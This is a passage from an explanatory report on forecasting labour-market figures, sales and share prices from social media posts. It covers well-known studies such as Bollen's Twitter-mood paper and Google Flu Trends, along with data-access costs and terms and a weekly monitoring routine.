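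### Claims, job losses and unemployment

An index of job-loss posts can track job losses accurately and still mispredict the unemployment rate. In spring 2020, several labour market measures that normally move together diverged. *Labor Markets During the COVID-19 Crisis* used a large household survey to estimate that 20 million Americans had lost their jobs by 6 April, far more than new unemployment claims implied. It also estimated that the unemployment rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, because the official definition counts only people who are looking for work and many of the newly jobless were not. The share of people working or looking for work fell by 7 points.

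Forecasting claims in those weeks required knowing how many people had lost work, how many had managed to apply and whether they qualified. Posts contain little information about the last two. Aizenman and colleagues may have found their indicator so useful in the same period because they compared it with official measures of unemployment as well as with claims.

The most common phrase on the 75-item list appears to be "I need a job", which a student looking for summer work might write as readily as somebody who has just been dismissed, so an index built on it mixes job loss with job search. Phrases such as "I got laid off today" are better suited to forecasting unemployment claims, while a forecaster interested in the unemployment rate has reason to keep both kinds of phrase. Antenucci and colleagues built separate indexes for losing a job and looking for one.

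### Vacancies and fake job adverts

Researchers can also use posts to measure demand for workers. Sobol, Tonneau and colleagues (2024), in *280 Characters to Employment*, used a classifier to find 173 million tweets that probably advertised jobs. Removing duplicates left 133 million, and 22 million of those named both an occupation and a place in the United States. They used these to build a monthly index by city and occupation for 2015 to 2022.

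Each state's share of the advertised jobs closely followed its share in JOLTS, the official survey of job openings, with a rank correlation of 0.92 overall and 0.74 among the smallest states. State populations would probably also correlate well with JOLTS, because larger states have more openings. The advertised jobs over-represented managers and professionals and under-represented service and sales workers.

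Improving a forecast is a harder test for the index, and the gain was tiny. The researchers forecast monthly employment rates by state and occupation, fitting the equation to the first half of the period and testing it on the second. Adding the Twitter index lowered the RMSE by 0.85 per cent on average across occupations and 0.73 per cent across states. An improvement below 1 per cent is unlikely to justify the cost of the data. However, the researchers were forecasting employment, not vacancies, and a baseline that uses last month's employment rate is very hard to beat because the rate changes so little.

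For job adverts, unlike job-loss posts, automated accounts are often the best source. A job board that tweets every new vacancy provides the data the index needs, but a bot filter would remove it. However, changes in how such accounts post can distort the index. Indiana and Louisiana were over-represented mainly because of large numbers of job tweets in 2015 and 2016, which need not mean that employers there were hiring more.

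Some job adverts do not correspond to a real vacancy. An employer may leave one up to collect CVs for later or to look as if the business is growing. A recruiter may repost a position that has already been filled, and a fraudster may invent one to obtain applicants' personal details. JOLTS, by contrast, counts an opening only if a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively looking for someone from outside. A tweet does not show whether a job meets these conditions. Sobol and colleagues excluded deliberate manipulation from the scope of their work and did not model how long each vacancy stayed open.

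Their method removes duplicate adverts only within the same month, so an advert reposted the next month is counted again. Suppose a company advertises 100 new jobs in March and fills them all. In April it has only 20 new jobs, but its software also reposts the 100 old adverts. The count rises from 100 to 120, while the number of real openings falls from 100 to 20.

The share of empty adverts probably varies, so they could do more harm than a steady share of silent bots. Companies can stop hiring long before they take down their adverts, and fraudsters find more applicants when work is scarce. Both would push the index up as the labour market weakens, when it should fall.

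About 86 per cent of the vacancy tweets contained a link, so a program could check each page regularly and stop counting the job when the advert disappears or stops accepting applications. It could also count a repeated advert only once, however many months it runs. JOLTS also includes data on hires, and if adverts rise for several months while hires don't, the forecaster should give the index less weight. This check is slow because JOLTS is published roughly two months after the period it covers.

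### When official figures are late or disputed

Interest in unofficial job figures rises when the official ones are missing or people stop trusting them. Both happened in the United States in 2025. In August President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report that also revised earlier months sharply downwards. A government shutdown then delayed the September report until 20 November.

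Posts are only one possible substitute, and often not the best one. The Hamilton Project's *Lessons Learned from the Use of Nontraditional Data during COVID-19* (2023) also lists daily payroll data on small businesses from Homebase and daily job postings from the recruitment site Indeed, among others. The payroll company ADP processes pay for about 26 million American workers, a fifth of private employment, according to Cajner et al. (2020), who could use its data to track employment weekly. Payroll records show that an employer paid somebody, and they are much harder to fake than posts. Forecasters with access to such data should include them in the baseline and measure how much posts improve the forecast. Posts may still add information about self-employed people, who don't appear on employers' payrolls, or about towns too small for the payroll sample.

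Lee and colleagues' results suggest roughly how well posts could fill a short gap in official figures. Without the latest weekly count, the baseline's RMSE rose from 0.46 to 0.67 standard deviations, and adding the index brought it back below 0.46. A gap of several months would be harder to fill because the forecaster could no longer refit the equation or notice that it had stopped working. The Michigan index broke down while official figures were still available to reveal the problem.

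An index can help to settle a dispute about a sudden jump in the official count, as it could have in Connecticut in 2020 or California in 2013. It is much less help when critics say that the official figures have been drifting away from the truth for years, because the forecaster has been fitting the index to those same figures and it will have the same drift. Checking the level of the official count requires a source that doesn't depend on it, such as payroll or tax records.

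A public argument about the figures also leads more people to post about unemployment, and gives partisans on both sides a new reason to invent job losses or mock them. Even an index of self-disclosures may then contain more fake reports than usual.

### Posts about AI taking jobs

Many people write that artificial intelligence (AI) is taking jobs or soon will, but the number of such posts is mostly a measure of how worried people are, rather than an early sign of job losses. The writer usually has a job and is talking about other people or about the future. JoblessBERT would give such posts scores near zero, as it does for general comments about layoffs.

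The number of these posts also follows the news. Suppose that in an ordinary week 2,000 of a million active users write that AI will take people's jobs, and 50 write that they have lost their own job to it. A well-known company then announces layoffs and mentions AI. The next week 20,000 people post about it, while the number who report losing a job is still 50. An index of mentions has risen tenfold with no change in reported job losses. People who already expected such layoffs are the most likely to see and repeat the story, so the 20,000 posts are far from independent opinions.

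Counting only the 50 would be better but still a poor measure of displacement. People who lose their jobs often don't know the real reason, and an employer may prefer to blame new technology rather than falling sales. A company can also use software instead of hiring replacements when people leave, in which case nobody has a job loss to report. The weekly claims count doesn't record whether software took over the work. Without a reliable official series for displacement, a forecaster has nothing to fit the index to and cannot measure its error.

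Forecasting jobs five or ten years ahead is more fundamentally difficult, because no link between posts and employment has yet lasted long enough to justify it. Job-loss posts are useful because they provide information a few days early. In the Michigan study, the economists seemed to have absorbed that information within a week, and Lee and colleagues forecast no more than two weeks before the official release. A five-year forecast can be independently tested only once every five years, so even 20 years of posts would provide only four tests, and Twitter's users, rules and owner all changed within that time.

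Employment records by occupation and evidence of what employers have automated are a better guide to the labour market of the 2030s than posts. Worry about AI can still be worth measuring when it affects what people do next. A college might find that applications for a translation course fall when more young people expect software to do the work, whether or not they are right. Even then, surveying applicants with the same question every year would probably measure the worry better than posts, and the college could use the survey as a baseline for judging a social media index.

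## Forecasting sales and share prices from posts

Sales forecasts are easy to check against sales records, but sellers have a motive to post fake praise for their products. Share price forecasts are also easy to check, because exchanges record prices to the second, but many people want to move those prices, and many more read the same posts hoping to predict them. The best-known study of each kind of forecast dates from 2010, used Twitter data and reported very high accuracy.

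### Film openings

Asur and Huberman (2010), in *Predicting the Future With Social Media*, tried to forecast films' opening-weekend earnings. They searched Twitter for words from film titles and collected 2.89 million tweets by 1.2 million users about 24 films released between November 2009 and February 2010. They left out films such as *2012* because they could not separate tweets about the film from tweets about the year.

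Their main measure, the number of tweets per hour in the week before release, had a correlation of 0.90 with opening revenue. *Transylmania* averaged 2.75 tweets an hour and took $263,941, a record low for a film showing at more than 1,000 sites. *Twilight: New Moon* averaged 1,366 and took $142 million.

The best version of their equation used the tweet rate on each of the seven days before release and the number of cinemas. Its adjusted R² was 0.973, so it accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in revenue between films, after correcting for the number of inputs. The benchmark was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which players trade shares in films with play money. An equation with the game's prices in place of the tweet rates had an adjusted R² of 0.965.

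The margin is tiny, and the researchers scored both equations on the same 24 films they had used to fit them. Eight inputs are a lot for 24 films. R² also depends heavily on the biggest hits, so an equation can be far off in percentage terms on small films and still score well. Even among the hits, the tweet rate was only a rough guide to revenue. *New Moon* had 13 per cent more tweets an hour than *Avatar* but earned 84 per cent more.

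Asur and Huberman did not report how well the number of cinemas predicted revenue by itself, which would have been the natural baseline. *Using Social Media to Predict the Future* (2017), a review of the field, describes another study that made this comparison for total revenue. Cinema numbers alone gave an R² of 0.68, and adding data on each film's fan page raised it to 0.88. The posts seem to have helped there, though far less than a figure of 0.97 suggests.

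The tone of tweets improved the forecasts only after people had seen the films. For the second weekend, the average tweet rate alone gave an adjusted R² of 0.79, and adding the ratio of positive to negative tweets raised it to 0.92. The ratio for *The Blind Side* rose from 5.0 to 9.7 after release, and its takings grew from $34 million to $40 million. *New Moon* became less popular on Twitter, and its takings fell from $142 million to $42 million.

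Wong, Sen and Chiang (2012), in *Why Watching Movie Tweets Won't Tell the Whole Story?*, compared Twitter users' opinions of films with those on the review sites IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. Twitter users could differ markedly from other people online, both in their ratings and in how much they favoured Oscar-nominated films. Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, even say that this work discredited the box-office result. The difference in opinions weakens the second-weekend forecast more than the first-weekend forecast, which relied on how much people tweeted rather than on their opinions.

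However, tweet counts would be cheap to fake. *New Moon* earned about $104,000 for each tweet per hour, and *Avatar* about $63,000. At those ratios, an extra 100 tweets an hour for a week, or 16,800 in total, would add between $6 million and $10 million to the forecast. A studio that wanted cinemas to give its film more screens would have a reason to buy the extra tweets.

### Retail sales

Shops sell the same products for months or years, so their own records make a much stronger baseline. In *The Operational Value of Social Media Information*, Cui, Gallino and colleagues (2018) used an online clothing retailer's data on sales, advertising and promotions to forecast its daily sales, with and without public information from Facebook. They tested the forecasts on data they had not used to build them, and measured the average gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales.

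| Forecast | Average error | Typical miss if the shop sells 1,000 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own forecast | 11.97% | 120 items |
| Best method, company records only | 7.21% | 72 items |
| Best method, company records and Facebook | 5.73% | 57 items |

The best method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Adding Facebook data cut its error by about a fifth, with improvements of 13 to 23 per cent across forecast horizons. But three quarters of the total improvement over the company's own forecast came from better use of records it already had. A retailer should therefore improve its ordinary forecast before buying social media data.

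The method also matters. The business site SmartCompany reported that some of the weaker models did worse than the baseline even with the extra data. The study did not establish why the Facebook data helped. Antonio Moreno, one of the researchers, suggested that it may reflect word of mouth and how much attention customers give the brand.

*Evaluating the impact of social-media on sales forecasting* (Kolchyna, 2017), a doctoral thesis at University College London, tested more brands and found less consistent gains. It forecasts next-day sales of 18 brands between 2013 and 2015 by adding data from Twitter, Facebook and Google searches to a baseline of past sales. For 14 of the brands, the best model used at least one of these sources.

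That count overstates the value of the online data, because Kolchyna chose the best model for each brand after comparing the models' errors. The best model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin for 11 brands, but for two of those it used no online data, and the gain came from a different forecasting method. Six of the other nine models included Google searches, which leaves three brands where Facebook or Twitter data improved the forecast without them. The largest improvement, 40 per cent, reduced one brand's average error from 474 to 284 per cent of sales, which is still too large for the forecast to be useful for ordering stock.

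The comparison is fairer when the forecasting method stays the same. With ordinary linear regression, adding Google search data reduced the forecast error for 12 brands, Facebook data for eight and Twitter data for seven. Twitter data made the forecasts worse for the other 11.

Kolchyna also predicted whether sales would go up or down the next day. Predictions from past sales alone were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for online data alone and 68 per cent for all the data together. The past-sales baseline contained no prices or promotions, so if a brand announced a discount on Twitter, the tweets could seem to explain sales that the discount had caused.

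### New products

Past sales are of little help in forecasting demand for a new product. *The Value of Social Media Data in Fashion Forecasting* describes work with three multinational retailers that combined their own records with Twitter and Google search data to predict which colours of clothing and fits of jeans would sell. According to INFORMS's *The Predictive Power of Social Media*, the forecasts had out-of-sample errors 24 to 57 per cent smaller than those from the retailers' current practice, and were available months before the season began, early enough to change the first factory order.

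Social media posts may improve a forecast much less than a comparison with the company's current forecast suggests, because that comparison also includes the gain from a better forecasting method. In the study by Cui and colleagues, replacing the company's forecast with a better method cut the error by 40 per cent before any Facebook data was added. Retailers need to know how much of the improvement comes from the method and how much from the posts.

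For promotional products, which sell for a short time and have little sales history, *Investigation of Social Media Metrics With* (2025) reports that figures from the company's paid Facebook adverts predicted demand better than the other social media measures tested. These figures partly reflect how much the company spent, so the advertising budget belongs in the baseline. Outsiders can't easily fake the figures by posting, though bots that click on adverts could still distort them.

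Posts may also help to forecast how demand will split between similar products. *Unveiling the power of social networks in demand prediction* used a year of daily sales from a fast-fashion retailer that sold the same sneakers in two colours. Likes, comments and shares on the retailer's Facebook page improved the forecasts. Liu et al. (2021) found that customer engagement data improved forecasts for a Chinese start-up that sells through social media, and reduced the cost of holding stock. They had only 71 weeks of data, too few to be sure that a modest gain would last.

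### Twitter mood and the Dow Jones

Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) made the most famous claim about share prices in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, using tweets in which people described themselves rather than tweets about shares. They collected 9.9 million tweets posted between February and December 2008, kept those with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me", and dropped any with links to avoid spam. One program scored the remaining tweets as positive or negative, and another scored them on six moods: calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy.

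They then tested whether mood on previous days helped to explain the daily change in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies:

change today = constant + (changes on the last n days, each with its own weight) + (mood on the last n days, each with its own weight)

If the mood terms improve the fit by more than chance would, economists say that mood "Granger-causes" the change, although this shows only that mood came first and carried some information about the change. Calm passed this test at the 10 per cent level for every n from two to six days. General positive mood passed only for one day, and happiness only for six.

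The researchers tested seven mood series at seven values of n, for a total of 49 tests. Even if none of the moods had predictive value, about five tests should pass at the 10 per cent level, and seven did. The five results for calm also overlap, because the six-day version includes the data in the two-day version, so they are closer to one finding than to five.

Bollen and colleagues got the more striking result from a neural network trained on data up to 28 November 2008. It correctly predicted whether the Dow would rise or fall on 13 of the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. Their abstract gives this accuracy as 87.6 per cent, though 13 out of 15 is 86.7 per cent. Someone tossing a coin would do as well only about once in 270 attempts, but the researchers tried several combinations of moods, which made a lucky result more likely. The test was also far too short. A model that is right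 55 per cent of the time would be valuable to a trader, but distinguishing it reliably from a coin toss takes about 400 trading days.

Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, raised tens of millions of dollars to trade on forecasts based on social media posts. It closed in less than a year. The owners then sold what remained for about £120,000, compared with a guide price of £5 million.

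### Why the effect disappeared

Lachanski had noticed that Bollen and colleagues had access to tweets from before 28 February 2008 but left them out without explanation. Lachanski and Pav bought tweets matching the same phrases from Twitter and recovered about 90 per cent of the original data; the rest had probably been deleted. They also extended the sample back to July 2007.

The original scoring program was private, and Bollen and colleagues gave no meaningful response to requests for help. Lachanski and Pav therefore wrote their own, using words for composure and anxiety, and chose the version whose chart looked most like the published one. This measure was weakly linked with the Dow in the original period, but the link was no longer statistically significant in the longer period.

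They then forecast 40 trading days at the end of 2008 that they had not used for fitting. The baseline, which used only the Dow's own recent changes, got the direction right on 24 days. Adding mood raised that to 25 and lowered the RMSE from 273.5 points to 272.7. The Dow's daily change had a standard deviation of 289 points, so neither forecast was much use. In a more flexible model that allowed for curved relationships, adding mood reduced the number of correct days from 27 to 23, although the RMSE improved.

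Another possible fault is that a forecast uses data from after the day it is supposed to be made. Bollen and colleagues described a way of adjusting each day's mood score by comparing it with an average that includes the days before and after. Suppose that calm normally scores 5, but a crash on Tuesday cuts that day's score to 2. The average for Sunday to Tuesday is then 4, so Monday's score is 1 above average, whereas without the crash it would have equalled the average. Monday's adjusted score therefore appears to predict the crash, although it was calculated using Tuesday's score.

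The researchers said they did not adjust the scores for the neural network, but it is unclear whether they did so for the 49 tests. Lachanski and Pav could not reproduce the effect by adjusting their own scores in this way, so the leak is only suspected. They blame the original result mainly on the number of possible mood measures, the choice of dates and journals' tendency to publish positive findings. Their measure was not identical to the original, and they had no access to deleted tweets. Still, the effect depends on a private scoring program and eight months of data, and those who believe in it need to explain why.

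### Later studies of investors' posts

Later researchers mostly studied posts about shares, over much longer periods. In *Market Signals from Social Media*, Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined data from StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha for 2013 to 2021. They built one index of sentiment (how bullish the posts are) and another of attention (how many posts there are), covering the 1,500 companies that StockTwits users discussed most. To exclude bots, they dropped accounts that had posted more than 1,000 times in a day, though a persona that posts 20 times a day would pass that filter.

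For each company, they first removed the part of the signal explained by news, official filings and the previous year's average. They then gave larger companies more weight and combined the platforms' signals using principal components analysis, the method Antenucci and colleagues had used with job-loss phrases.

High sentiment typically followed five days of rising prices, and prices then lost some of that gain over the next 20 days. High attention typically followed falling prices, which continued to fall. Both indexes therefore predicted lower returns, but for different reasons, and a forecaster who combined them into a single count of bullish posts couldn't tell the two patterns apart. In an earlier draft, Cookson and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in sentiment predicted a 20-day S&P 500 return 0.37 percentage points lower.

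That is a small effect. If 20-day returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, a typical figure for the US market, sentiment explains (0.37 ÷ 4.5)², or less than 1 per cent, of their variation. A small edge can still be profitable if a trader uses it often. Cookson and colleagues simulated a strategy that changed its holdings daily according to the two indexes, and it earned on average 4.6 per cent a year more than a safe investment. Its Sharpe ratio, the average extra return divided by how much that return fluctuates, was 1.2. Pav calculated that Bollen and colleagues' accuracy, if it lasted, would imply a ratio above eight, far higher than that of any published strategy for timing the market.

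Lachana and Schröder also found that the tone of market articles on Seeking Alpha was related to short-term returns but caused no permanent change in prices. One would expect this if the articles affected some investors' mood but contained little new information about companies.

Posts about a single company relate to returns differently from the market-wide indexes. Positive sentiment tends to be followed by a slightly higher return the next day, and a burst of attention by a lower one. University of Toronto's *Study explores how social media can yield signals on financial markets* describes an earlier paper by Lu and co-authors, in which professional investors' posts predicted the next day's return better than those of novices and influencers.

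The sentiment signal for individual companies then disappeared after January 2021, when small investors on Reddit drove up the price of GameStop, a struggling chain of video-game shops. The change came from new users, while existing users' posts remained as informative as before. Removing bots would not have prevented this, because most of the newcomers were real people. A forecaster who had recorded when each account first posted could have separated the two groups.

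### Why prices are harder than sales

A sales forecast does not change what customers want. If posts show that people like a new pair of headphones, they will still like them after the retailer has read the posts, so the retailer can use the same signal every season as long as the link between posting and buying holds.

A price forecast can lose its value as traders act on it. Suppose a share costs £100 and posts reliably indicate that it will be worth £102 tomorrow. The first trader to notice buys at £100, others who read the same posts pay £101, and by the end of the day the price is close to £102. Tomorrow's return is then almost zero, even though the forecast was correct. Services that deliver Reddit sentiment to banks and fund managers within seconds speed this up. To profit from the same feed, an outsider needs either a faster system or a better interpretation of the posts.

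An index built from posts can add more to a forecast based on last month's sales than to one based on today's share price. Last month's sales leave out much of what customers may do next, but the share price already reflects the opinions of everyone who has traded on the posts. The little that an index can add to the price often comes from a temporary mistake by investors, and the forecaster then profits because the posts were wrong. For example, Cookson and colleagues found that investors' optimism reversed within 20 days.

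Price forecasts also face more fake posts. Before a product launches, usually only the seller has much to gain from faking interest in it, and a retailer can ask its suppliers what promotion they have paid for. With shares, every owner has a motive to fake interest, and gains as soon as other people buy. The whole US market is much harder to move than a tiny company's shares, so market-wide indexes are safer from promoters, but not from the one-sided feeds that real investors choose for themselves.

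### Search data and transaction records

Kolchyna found that Google searches predicted sales more consistently than posts did. She suggests this may be because people who search for a brand are often about to buy it, while people who post about it may only be answering a friend or reacting to an advert. Searches also gave more warning, since sales responded to a change in searches after about 14 days on average, compared with nine days for Facebook and seven for Twitter.

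Search data is also free, and marketing agencies would find it harder to present searches as public enthusiasm because nobody else sees them. Posts can help show whether people are pleased or angry, which searches can't.

Any sales forecast should rely first on the company's own records, which show who paid and at what price. An investor estimating a retailer's sales before the retailer publishes them has only the information available to outsiders, so posts and searches may be more useful to the investor than to the retailer.

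For share prices, posts seem to contain information that search data lack. Measures of news, Google searches and activity on Bloomberg terminals explained only 2.8 per cent of the daily variation in Cookson and colleagues' sentiment index and 18.2 per cent in their attention index. This difference alone does not make posts useful, but their results on trading volume held after they allowed for several of these measures.

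Posts are most likely to improve a forecast when better sources are missing. This happens with new products, such as a film or next spring's colours. It also happens after a sudden event, such as a celebrity wearing a particular coat, when last week's sales don't help predict the coming orders and posts may appear a day or two before them. Posts can also help in a place where the forecaster has no shop and no sales data, but the forecaster then has to take the link between posting and buying from elsewhere, and it may be wrong for that place.

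The table compares the main targets, including unemployment claims.

| Target | What the posts measure | Incentive to manipulate | Best evidence of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly unemployment claims | People's own job losses | Low | RMSE 54 per cent lower over 2020–2022, with much of the gain from one week |
| A film's opening weekend | Attention before release | Moderate, mainly the studio | Adjusted R² of 0.973 against 0.965 for a play-money market, with no film held out (Asur and Huberman) |
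| An online shop's daily sales | Attention to the brand and word of mouth | Moderate, from the seller and rivals | Average error of 5.73 per cent against 7.21 without posts, out of sample (Cui and colleagues) |
| Colours and fits of new clothes | Changes in taste | Low to moderate | Error 24 to 57 per cent below current practice, with search data included (INFORMS) |
| The Dow's direction the next day | The public's general mood | Low | 25 of 40 days right against 24 without posts (Lachanski and Pav) |
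| The US market over 20 trading days | Investors' optimism and attention | Moderate, but the market is hard to move | Sharpe ratio of 1.2 in a simulation on past data (Cookson and colleagues) |
| A large company's share price the next day | Investors' opinions | High | A slight gain from sentiment, which vanished after January 2021 |
| A tiny company's share price | Often paid promotion | Very high | Prices rose and then fell after paid articles, but investors could not identify those articles at the time |

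## Monitoring the forecast after launch

An index can pass every test before launch and stop working later, as the Michigan job-loss index did in 2014. The people posting on a platform change, and so do its rules and software. Once an index affects decisions, some people also start posting to influence it. The equation keeps producing plausible numbers, so the failure can go unnoticed unless someone checks for it.

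### Google Flu Trends

The best-documented failure of this kind involved search data rather than social media posts. Google Flu Trends used the number of searches for certain terms to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), typically arrive two weeks late. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the errors had begun long before. Google's estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011, and it overestimated flu levels in the 2011–12 season by more than half.

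"The Parable of Google Flu" traces some of the errors in Google Flu Trends to how the model was built. Google had compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by luck or because they also peak in winter. The engineers noticed a few of these, such as searches about high-school basketball, and removed them by hand. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season, and Google updated the model that year.

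Google also kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it reported that results now suggested further searches, and in February 2012 that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from flu, rose and fell with the errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used. Alarming news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which most people blamed at the time, can't explain more than two years of overestimates.

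A much simpler forecast would have been more accurate than Google's. Lazer and colleagues projected the CDC's late figures forward, adjusting for the season, and missed by 0.311 percentage points on average, against 0.486 for Google. An equation that used both sources and corrected for Google's recent errors missed by 0.232. The search data therefore still contained enough information to cut the error of the official-data forecast by a quarter. Google had run nearly the same model since 2009 instead of correcting it with each new CDC figure. In a reply to other researchers later that year, *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities*, Lazer and colleagues wrote that not every big data project has these problems.

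### What the platforms have changed

Lee and colleagues note that X's users and moderation have changed substantially since 2022. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, so outsiders can no longer easily measure how much the mix of users has changed. An equation fitted to the old users may be wrong for the new ones, even if every post is sincere.

X also removes accounts in batches. In October 2025 its head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had removed 1.7 million spam accounts in a week. Since November 2025 X has displayed its estimate of the country or region where each account operates. A forecaster can use this to drop accounts that claim to be in Ohio but post from abroad, although software that hides a user's location can make the estimate wrong. The filter has to cover older posts too, as with a new bot detector, or the index will jump.

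Reddit plans to require visitors to log in, starting with tests outside the United States, according to Bell's *Reddit will force users to log in* (2026). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants to curb scraping (automated copying of pages) and other automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Some regular readers may then open accounts and start posting. Reddit is also introducing language models that judge whether a post breaks a community's rules (The Next Web, 2026). These may remove different posts than the older rule-based software did, so a community's average mood could change on the day it switches.

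Some sudden changes are caused by technical faults. Pingoru's *Degraded performance on some X API endpoints* (2026) lists a major outage on 6 November and a ten-minute fault five days later in X's API, which other companies' software uses to collect posts. A raw count of mentions would have fallen unless the forecaster's program later collected the missing posts.

### What a firm can buy at the end of 2026

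X charges $0.005 for each post and $0.010 for each user profile, according to its pricing page. Xpoz (2026), which sells competing access, reports that these prices had not changed by October 2026 and that the monthly limit had risen from 2 million posts to 3 million. At the new limit, posts cost $15,000 a month.

Three million posts a month is enough for a narrow list of phrases. The Michigan phrases matched about 86,000 tweets a month in a sample of roughly a tenth of Twitter, so they would have matched about 860,000 across the whole platform. Buying that many would now cost $4,300 a month. Copying the method of Lee and colleagues would require 15.7 billion tweets, which would cost $78.5 million and take more than 400 years to buy at 3 million a month.

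X's pay-per-use API plan may not cover a business forecast. According to Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, the company intends the plan for hobbyists, commercial prototypes and applications with few users, and commercial uses still need an Enterprise plan. X's Enterprise page offers a custom quote, a committed contract and no limit on posts, but lists no price. Zernio, a software vendor, puts the minimum at about $42,000 a month. On that estimate, a firm could build and test an index at the lower price, then have to pay about half a million dollars a year to use it.

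The contract also limits what the firm may do with the posts. X's *Restricted use cases* forbids developers to infer a user's "negative financial status or condition", which seems to describe what a job-loss classifier does. It allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as user IDs, but counting each person once over seven days requires some record of who has already posted. It also bans using the API to calculate X's total number of active users or to analyse spam. Those bans concern benchmarking and competition, and checking one's own sample for bots has a different purpose. Even so, a firm should get X's written agreement before it builds either kind of measure.

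Since June 2025 X has banned the use of its posts to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model" (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API to fine-tune or train*). It is unclear whether the ban covers updating a small classifier built on an existing language model by retraining it on X posts.

Scraping posts from X's website breaks the contract, because X's developer checklist requires the official API. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises terms of service, reports that X's terms of 9 October 2026 set damages of $15,000 per million posts. That is three times what the same posts cost to buy.

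Reddit began charging large companies for data in 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and is now closing public access altogether. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit stopped accepting new requests on 31 October 2026 and ended its RSS feeds, which let software check for new posts without logging in, on 13 November. It will start cutting off unregistered applications on 12 January 2027 and close the rest in March, except for partners with written agreements.

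A firm starting in December 2026 therefore needs its own agreement with Reddit or a supplier that has one. Data365's *Reddit API Pricing 2026* says that Reddit publishes no commercial prices. The best public guide is the 2023 rate of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, which Xpoz's *Reddit API Pricing in 2026* (2026) still quotes. Data365 and Xpoz both sell alternatives to Reddit's API. A supplier's feed can also change. Babilai's *Reddit Data Restrictions* announced new limits on Brandwatch's Reddit data from January 2026. Firms that buy ready-made scores may also have no posts to check when a score jumps.

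### Access for researchers in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a separate way to get platform data, but a company cannot use it for its sales forecast. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers study publicly available data. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request unpublished data. In both cases, the researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.

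A university forecast of American unemployment claims would probably not meet the last condition, but a study of coordinated campaigns might. A company could then use the study's published findings to improve its filters. Platforms do not always give researchers the access they need. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data.

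### When people know about the index

Manipulation was apparently not among Google Flu Trends' problems, but Lazer and colleagues warned that it becomes more tempting as people get better at monitoring behaviour through open data. Tests on past data can't reveal this risk, because nobody was trying to manipulate the index when those posts appeared.

Suppose a chain of shops gives extra shelf space to any brand with 500 mentions a week on social media. Mentions predicted sales well in tests, but the chain later explains the rule to its suppliers. A brand with 300 mentions then offers a discount code to customers who post about it, and reaches 500. These customers are real and have bought the product, so a bot filter doesn't flag their posts. But 500 mentions now correspond to fewer buyers than they did in the tests, so the forecast is too high.

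Keeping the phrases and weights secret makes the index harder to manipulate, but secrecy prevented outsiders from checking Google's search terms. A reasonable compromise is to show the full method to an auditor who has no stake in the forecast. The forecaster can also calculate a second index from accounts that were active before anyone knew about the first. If the two indexes diverge, newer accounts are the likely reason. The second index will cover fewer accounts as people leave the platform, and it doesn't protect against someone who buys old accounts.

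A forecast sometimes changes the outcome it predicts. A shop that orders too few headphones because of a low forecast will run out, sell few, and conclude that the forecast was right. The forecaster should exclude weeks in which stock ran out when comparing the forecast with the baseline.

### A weekly check

The table lists seven things to check each week.

| Measure | What a change may mean | What to do first |
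|---|---|---|
| Posts received per hour | An outage, a spending limit or a supplier's new rules | Check the feed before treating a drop as a signal |
| Share of suspected bots | New bots, a purge, or real people posting more than usual | Read a random sample of the flagged accounts |
| Share of near-identical posts | A campaign, a share button or a popular slogan | Count the accounts involved and find the earliest posts |
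| Share of accounts under 90 days old | Invented personas, or a rush of real newcomers as in the GameStop episode | Recalculate the index without them |
| Mix of users by age, place and activity | The sample no longer resembles the one behind the equation | Compare the index with and without reweighting |
| Fitted coefficient on the index | Near zero: more noise or a weaker link. Sudden jump: often one unusual week | Refit without the latest weeks |
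| Error relative to the baseline | The index no longer helps, whatever the reason | Apply the stopping rule below |

The measures are more informative together. If the share of suspected bots falls sharply in the same week that a job-loss index rises, the platform has probably deleted silent bots. If the bot share hasn't changed, the rise is more likely to be real.

Seven checks also produce false alarms. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week and the checks are independent, at least one will go off in 30 per cent of weeks, and people will soon ignore the alarms. Setting each limit so that an ordinary week crosses it only 1 per cent of the time reduces this to three or four false alarms a year.

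The first five measures are available as soon as the posts arrive. The last two aren't available until the real figure comes out, which takes five days for unemployment claims and up to three months for a company's quarterly sales.

### When to return to the baseline

The forecaster should write the stopping rule down before launch, while nobody has a failing index to defend. One workable rule uses this ratio:

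ratio = RMSE of the forecast over the last 13 weeks ÷ RMSE of the baseline over the same weeks

To check whether the social media index is helping, the firm divides the error of the forecast that uses it by the error of the baseline forecast. The forecaster must save both forecasts before the outcome is known. A ratio below 1 means the index is helping. If the ratio is above 1 in two consecutive 13-week periods, the firm returns to the baseline.

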